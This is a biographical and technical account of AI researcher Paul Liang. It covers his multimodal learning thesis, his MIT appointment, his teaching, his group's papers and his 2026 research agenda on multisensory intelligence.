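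Liang puts the number of datasets in MultiBench at 15 in his introduction but 28 in Chapter 7. The introduction probably describes the first version, which covered only fusion. The table in Chapter 7 lists 16 fusion datasets, one of them an extension of MIMIC with chest X-rays, plus three for question answering, four for retrieval, one for reinforcement learning and four for using one modality to help with another. Parts of the chapter seem to predate the expansion, because its list of limitations still includes the lack of question answering and retrieval.

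On 9 of 15 fusion tests, a method from a different research area beat both the methods designed for the dataset and the best single-modality model. For example, accuracy on humour rose from 62.9% to 66.7%. These results support the case for a common benchmark, since researchers in one area were overlooking useful methods from another.

But no method was best everywhere. Many did well on the kind of data their inventors had used but worse on other kinds. Late fusion, which runs a separate model on each modality and joins the results near the end, was always above average but never the best. Models with higher accuracy usually stayed ahead when the data became noisy, but several of them lost accuracy faster.

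### Cross-modal attention

Chapter 8 is about signals that unfold at different speeds. A speaker may smile two seconds before saying the word the smile goes with, and a video has many more frames than words. Earlier systems usually averaged the sound and picture over each spoken word, which forces the signals into alignment.

Liang's first solution combined the signals in stages, choosing a few features at each stage and adding them to what it had already combined. On one sentiment dataset, three stages worked best, with 78.4% accuracy compared with 75.5% for one stage. Six stages gave 70.4%, probably because the model overfitted.

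The multimodal transformer, which he developed with colleagues, compares every moment in one modality with every moment in another. Take words as modality α and video as modality β. Learned weight matrices W turn each word into a query (Q), which represents what the word is looking for. Each video frame gets a key (K), which the model matches against the query, and a value (V), which holds the information to pass on:

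Q = X_α W_Q,  K = X_β W_K,  V = X_β W_V

Attention(α ← β) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

QKᵀ is a table of scores, one for each pair of word and frame. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax then turns each word's scores into weights that add up to 1. If a word has scaled scores of 2 and 0 for two frames, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, so the word takes most of its visual information from the first frame. The output has one entry per word, each made from the video. The model does this in all six directions between words, sound and video.

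On CMU-MOSEI with unaligned signals, the multimodal transformer reached 81.6% accuracy on sentiment, compared with 79.3% for the best earlier method. A transformer using only the words reached 77.4%, so sound and video added about four points. The models were small, with around 200,000 parameters in some tests, and their scores are now of historical interest.

Liang writes that these architectures "now underpin many of today's multimodal foundation models", and the MIT Media Lab made a similar claim when it announced his appointment in 2024. The basic operation comes from earlier work in machine translation, where the words of a translation attend to the words of the original. The team applied it between very different kinds of signal and showed that this removed the need to align them.

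Some large models since then have separate layers in which text attends to images, much as in the formula above. Others turn images or sound into tokens and put them in the same sequence as the text, so that ordinary attention connects everything. The second design is closer to a version the team tested and found weaker, at 78.9%, but the team's models were too small to show which design would work better at scale.

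### HighMMT

The multimodal transformer grows quickly as modalities are added, because it needs a module for each direction between each pair. Three modalities need six modules, and ten need 90. HighMMT, in Chapter 9, is a single model that shares most of its parameters across modalities and tasks. Liang writes in the introduction that it handles more than 10 modalities and 15 tasks, though in the chapter he counts exactly 10 modalities.

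To decide what to share, the team measured how well learning transfers. They trained a model on one modality, continued its training on a second, and compared its final error with that of a model trained only on the second:

T(X₁→X₂) = error after transfer − error without transfer

If T is positive, the head start did harm, which suggests that the modalities need different processing. The distance between two modalities is the sum of T in both directions, with negative values counted as zero. The team also measured the distance between pairs of modalities, to see whether, for example, speech and gesture combine in the same way as a robot's camera and force sensor. Modalities or pairs that are close then share parameters.

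Measuring every distance for ten combinations of modality and task requires training 100 models, but the team found that they could estimate many of the distances from fewer models.

Training starts with all parameters shared and then lets the groups specialise. Liang reports that HighMMT used a tenth of the parameters of separate models for each task and sometimes beat the best of them, especially on robot sensors, medical records and app screens. More than 92% of the neurons that process single modalities were involved in at least three of four tasks, compared with 10% in the layers that combine modalities. So a model can reuse much of its basic processing across very different signals, but how it combines them depends more on the task.

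### Limits and future work

Liang acknowledges that his estimates of the four parts contain errors from clustering and imperfect single-modality models. The estimates are also hard to interpret when a dataset has every kind of interaction. MultiBench's broad coverage has a drawback too, since a specialised model can use knowledge of its field that a general one lacks.

The last chapter covers limitations and future directions toward more general, interactive and safe multimodal AI. *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence* (Liang, 2026) extended this agenda to signals from the body, homes and cities.

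In the earlier chapters, Liang proposed some concrete future work on safety. He planned to add tests to MultiBench for social bias, for how well models estimate their own uncertainty, and for how well they perform when new data differ from the training data. He also suggested using the decomposition to learn representations that are fairer and protect privacy.

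## Appointment and research at MIT, 2024 to 2026

In the last months of his doctorate, Liang gave the same talk, which shared its title with his thesis, at a series of universities. His CV lists 13 stops, from Duke on 1 February 2024 to the University of Maryland on 10 April. He spoke at MIT in April. The talk began with how modalities combine, moved on to cross-modal attention, and ended with mental health, cancer prognosis and robot control, according to the abstract in the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences' *Paul Liang Presentation* (2024). These were almost certainly job talks, since he was applying for faculty posts at the time, though the hosts didn't advertise them that way.

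In the research statement he wrote for those applications, Liang set out three plans for his future research group. The first was to study which modalities to collect, and when. A doctor, for example, chooses the next test after seeing the results of the last one, and each extra signal adds cost and complexity as well as information. The second was to build agents that use images, video and sound to shop, book travel and do other tasks on the web, and later to transfer those skills to robots. The third was to use phones, wearable devices and conversation to track people's wellbeing and suggest activities, or to offer company to those who need emotional support.

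MIT announced his appointment on 24 June 2024. He spent that summer as a visiting researcher in the programme on AI, psychology and neuroscience at the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science in Berkeley. He started at MIT on 1 September as Assistant Professor of Artificial Intelligence and Human Experience.

### One post in two departments

Half of the post is in Media Arts and Sciences, the academic programme that the Media Lab runs within MIT's School of Architecture and Planning. The other half is in Electrical Engineering and Computer Science (EECS), which the School of Engineering and the Schwarzman College of Computing run together.

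Liang has to divide his teaching between the two, supervise students and help shape the academic culture of both. In its announcement, the MIT Media Lab said he would study the social, cultural, emotional and ethical sides of how people and AI interact. According to his CV, he is also affiliated with MIT's Institute for Data, Systems, and Society and with the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre.

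Joseph Paradiso, who helps lead the Media Arts and Sciences programme, welcomed Liang. He said the Media Lab had long built interfaces that combine several senses, and that Liang's methods for fusing sensory signals would take that work into "a new technical era".

Dava Newman, the Media Lab's director, praised his multisensory research too, but she conflated two projects when she said that his taxonomy of key principles addressed social bias in language models. The taxonomy is the framework from his Carnegie Mellon courses, and the bias papers came out before it and don't use it. In his research statement, Liang cites the taxonomy as a teaching resource and the bias papers as work on the safety of language models. Newman's second welcome, in MIT Media Lab's *New Faculty Appointments* (2024), was more general and didn't mention the taxonomy.

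### The Multisensory Intelligence group

The announcement listed two aims for Liang's new group: to build the foundations of AI that learns through many senses, and to improve human experience, which covered health, creative work, climate sensing, and "new senses" such as smell and taste. On his own website that summer, Liang added a third aim, responsible deployment, covering fairness, robustness, trust, privacy, and efficiency.

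By May 2025 the main aim had become "human-AI symbiosis across scales and sensory mediums". The Multisensory Intelligence Group now says it aims to improve productivity, creativity and wellbeing, and its summary no longer mentions climate, smell or taste. The group has kept fairness and privacy, and now also works on them by designing systems with the people they affect and by developing policy. Liang's 2026 speaker biography for MIT Technology Review gives his subject as "self-evolving multisensory AI". Self-evolving agents set themselves new tasks and check their own progress.

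The group grew quickly. Liang's CV from September 2025 names 37 current members:

| Position | Number |
|---|---|
| Media Arts and Sciences students | 4 |
| PhD students in EECS | 3 |
| PhD student in data, systems and society | 1 |
| Master of Engineering students in EECS | 16 |
| Undergraduate researchers | 6 |
| Visitors and postdocs | 7 |

Most of these people are on short stays. The eight students in the first three rows are closer to the group's core, and Liang thanks all eight in his 2026 vision paper.

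Liang and Wojciech Matusik, an EECS professor, won a grant from the MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium in May 2025 for "Multimodal Tactile Sensing for Robotics". The project extends their work on a glove that records what a person's hand feels while handling objects, so that a robot can learn from the recordings (Multisensory Intelligence Group, *Media Lab researchers awarded grants from MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium*, 2025). Video alone is poor training data for this because it shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. Devin Murphy, then an MIT student, was first author of the glove paper, which is about automatically designing the flexible circuits to fit each wearer.

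MIT Technology Review also mentions research awards from Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, without dates or amounts. Liang also works with partners in Singapore through M3S, an MIT research programme. One of their 2026 papers reconstructs moving scenes in three dimensions using an ordinary camera and an event camera. Instead of whole frames, an event camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel, which makes it good at capturing fast movement.

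### Teaching

| Term | Course | Taught with |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | Multimodal AI (MIT Open Learning) | Dimitris Bertsimas |
| Autumn 2024 | AI for Human Communication (MIT Open Learning) | none listed |
| Spring 2025 | 6.390 Introduction to Machine Learning | Shen Shen, Vince Monardo, Priya Donti, Manolis Kellis |
| Spring 2025 | MAS.S60 How to AI (Almost) Anything | none listed |
| Autumn 2025 | MAS.S63 Affective Computing and Multimodal Interaction | Rosalind Picard |
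| Spring 2026 | MAS.S60 / 6.S985 Modeling: Multimodal AI | Dimitris Bertsimas, Sang-Gook Kim, Jinhua Zhao |

The two Open Learning courses and his part in 6.390 rest on his CV alone.

Of Liang's courses, How to AI (Almost) Anything is the most his own. Its name follows the pattern of other Media Lab courses, such as How To Grow (Almost) Anything. Students learned the basics of modern deep learning, then applied them to data that AI researchers seldom use, such as art, smell and taste. MIT's *How To AI (Almost) Anything* (2025) describes two one-hour meetings a week, with readings, discussion and a large research component. Two of Liang's graduate students, Chanakya Ekbote and David Dai, were the teaching assistants. MIT OpenCourseWare's *How to AI (Almost) Anything* has since made the lecture notes, readings and assignments available online for anyone to use.

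In 2026 Liang taught the course jointly with professors of management, mechanical engineering and urban planning, and students needed 6.390 or its equivalent to enrol. The course's old title became its nickname. The six topics in MIT EECS's *Spring 2026 Subjects* are very close to the six challenges he had taught at Carnegie Mellon, from representation to quantification. He had published a revised list in January, a few weeks before the course began, but the course description still had the earlier one.

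In his course with Picard, who named affective computing in the 1990s, he returned to the subject of his first papers. Students brought half-formed project ideas to the third class and had to present a plan and an initial study design two weeks later.

### Honours and citations

Liang has held the Sony Corporation Career Development chair since 2024, according to his CV. Forbes put him on its 30 Under 30 list for science in 2025. The CV also lists him as a finalist for an outstanding paper certification that year, but he was one of hundreds of authors on the paper, BIG-Bench.

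According to M3S, a paper on language models that act over many turns, with Zijian Zhou as first author and Liang as last, won the best paper award at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025. The three honours from Liang's student years were not best paper awards. The workshop paper then went to ICLR 2026, one of the main machine learning conferences.

In September 2025, Liang reported 17,000 Google Scholar citations and an h-index of 44, meaning 44 of his papers had at least 44 citations each. Many of these citations must be to papers from his Carnegie Mellon years, since papers take time to collect citations.

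### Research from the group

Liang's CV also shows how his role has changed. It lists 25 publications dated 2025. He is first author of only one, a conference course, and last author of nine. In machine learning, the last author usually heads the group that did the work.

He is the last of four authors on QoQ-Med, a model for clinical data that Dai led. NeurIPS gave it an oral presentation in 2025, its most selective category. The training method builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer i gets a reward rᵢ. Training then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

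Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to answer as it did in the right one.

GRPO does not account for where a question came from, which is a problem in medicine. If 90 of every 100 training questions are about chest X-rays and ten are about heart traces, the X-rays will dominate training, and the average score can rise while the model stays poor at heart traces. QoQ-Med uses a "domain-aware" version of GRPO so that training can treat kinds of medical data differently. Liang identifies the general problem in his vision paper and describes adaptive rescaling as one way to balance very different data during reinforcement learning.

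Megan Tjandrasuwita led *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment* (2025), again with Liang as the last of four authors. The paper follows the surprising finding that a vision model and a language model trained separately can still organise the world in similar ways, so that a simple linear mapping translates between their representations. Some researchers expect this similarity to increase as models grow.

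The study is about when such alignment appears. Liang writes in his vision paper that alignment is limited when modalities carry unequal information or differ greatly in form, which fits the thesis. For example, a photograph of a dog on a beach shows the colour of its collar, but the caption "a dog on a beach" doesn't. If the two representations matched perfectly, the photograph's representation would have to leave out the collar. That does no harm if the task is to find photographs of dogs, but it makes a question about the collar impossible to answer. More alignment is therefore a poor goal in itself when a task depends on information unique to one modality. A related paper from the group introduces a new way to estimate the thesis's four parts, using normalising flows.

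In another of the group's papers, unrelated to combining senses, Ekbote, Liang and five colleagues proved that a transformer with two layers can represent an induction head for a Markov chain of any order. In a chain of order k, the next symbol depends only on the last k symbols. An induction head finds earlier occurrences of those k symbols and uses what followed them to predict the next symbol. For example, if k = 2 and the text has contained "A B C", it would predict C the next time "A B" appears. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't address whether training finds them.

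Liang had a smaller part in two studies from 2026. He was the twelfth of 20 authors on *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The title gives the central finding, and an example with invented numbers shows how it could happen. Suppose teamwork corrects half of a model's errors, but miscommunication adds new errors on 5% of tasks. A model that is right 60% of the time alone would reach 75% in a team, while one that is right 95% of the time alone would fall to 92.5%. With these numbers, teamwork stops helping once a model is right 90% of the time alone.

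This affects Liang's own plans, because his vision paper presents systems of several language models as a promising alternative to one unified model, especially for long and complex tasks. If stronger models gain less from collaboration, the case for such systems will have to rest more on control and interpretability than on accuracy.

In the other study, he was third of five authors, after Anku Rani, a student in his group, and Valdemar Danry. They found that talking with an AI system reduced people's belief in misinformation but built no lasting skill at spotting it. Someone can drop a false belief because a chatbot explained the error, yet be no better prepared for the next false story. The MIT Media Lab's publicity went further than the paper's title, which describes the lack of a lasting gain in skill rather than a loss. The lab warned that AI can make people worse at detecting fake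 news, and compared the effect to the way satellite navigation has weakened people's sense of direction.

### The 2026 vision paper

Liang, the only author, posted *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence* on 8 January 2026 and revised it twice within a week. The paper is a research agenda for the next decade and contains no new experiments. He calls its three themes sensing, science and synergy.

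Sensing brings new kinds of signal into AI. Wireless signals can reveal people behind a wall. Gas sensors can detect the airborne chemicals that make up a smell, and wearable devices can release smells as well as detect them. Liang also includes taste, temperature and the feel of food in the mouth. He describes smell and taste as understudied, whereas vision already has large general models.

The science theme continues Liang's thesis work. The four-part split of information works for two modalities and describes a whole dataset. Liang wants to extend it to more modalities, single examples and interactions that change over time. He also wants to know when one unified model is better than several specialised parts. Unified models can pass knowledge from one modality to another but are harder to interpret and control.

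Training is another problem. In modality collapse, a model relies on one dominant signal and ignores the rest. For instance, a sarcasm detector might learn only from the words, because they are the easiest to use. Models also learn from different modalities at different speeds, so a model may already be overfitting to one when it has barely started learning from another. Liang concludes that the training method should depend on the data, whereas most current methods treat all data alike.

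Synergy, the third theme, contains six technical challenges. Liang doesn't pair them with his earlier six, but his definitions suggest this match:

| Earlier challenge | 2026 challenge | Emphasis in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Integration | Adapting large pretrained models; coping with missing or noisy signals |
| Alignment | Alignment | Alignment that emerges without direct training; continuous signals |
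| Reasoning | Reasoning | Thinking in images, video or internal states as well as words |
| Generation | Generation | Real-time output; support for human creativity |
| Transference | Generalisation | Transfer among many modalities; effects of scale |
| Quantification | none | Mostly moved to the science theme |
| none | Experience | Long interactions with people and physical surroundings |

Liang says the difference is that he now gives more attention to how foundation models scale, interact and affect human experience. Most of the table therefore shows his research being updated for large models, though the focus on human experience is new.

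Some of the older challenges have also become harder. Generation now includes streaming, where a model has to produce output before it has seen all the input. An AI commentating on a live game can't use the ending to understand the beginning, as a model captioning a finished video can. In reasoning, the difficulty is deciding what to reward, because a computer can check the answer to a sum but has no similar way to check whether someone responded well to a friend's bad news.

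Generalisation is harder when data for some pairs of modalities is missing. Researchers may have images paired with text, and text paired with audio, but no images paired with audio. Language can then link images and audio. The number of pairs that could be missing grows quickly as modalities are added, and ten modalities make 45 possible pairs. Liang hopes for "meta scaling laws" that would predict how a completely new modality will behave before researchers have collected much data in it.

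Under experience, he imagines systems that sense a person's attention, emotion and memory and respond immediately. They might produce sights, sounds and touch for a game, or smells and tastes for a personal diet. He would judge them over many interactions, by measures such as rapport and mutual satisfaction. He also thinks that creative tools should gradually withdraw their help so that people become more capable on their own. The misinformation study is a good reason to design them that way.

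The paper discusses risks but has no section on them. Liang defines generalisation to include the risks of transferring knowledge between modalities, and wants to predict how risks change with scale. He asks for agents that express uncertainty and defer to human experts, and for generative models that credit their training data. He also calls for attention to fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. He mentions privacy only in passing, writing that networked sensors "can safely and privately analyze the human and physical world".

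Privacy is the weakest part of the agenda. The 2021 mood study showed that even phone data can reveal a person's identity. Sensors in homes, on bodies and across cities would collect far more, including data from visitors and passers-by who never agreed to take part. Liang has worked on technical remedies before, and his group lists privacy among its aims. But none of the vision paper's 30 open directions, which span its six challenges, is about privacy.
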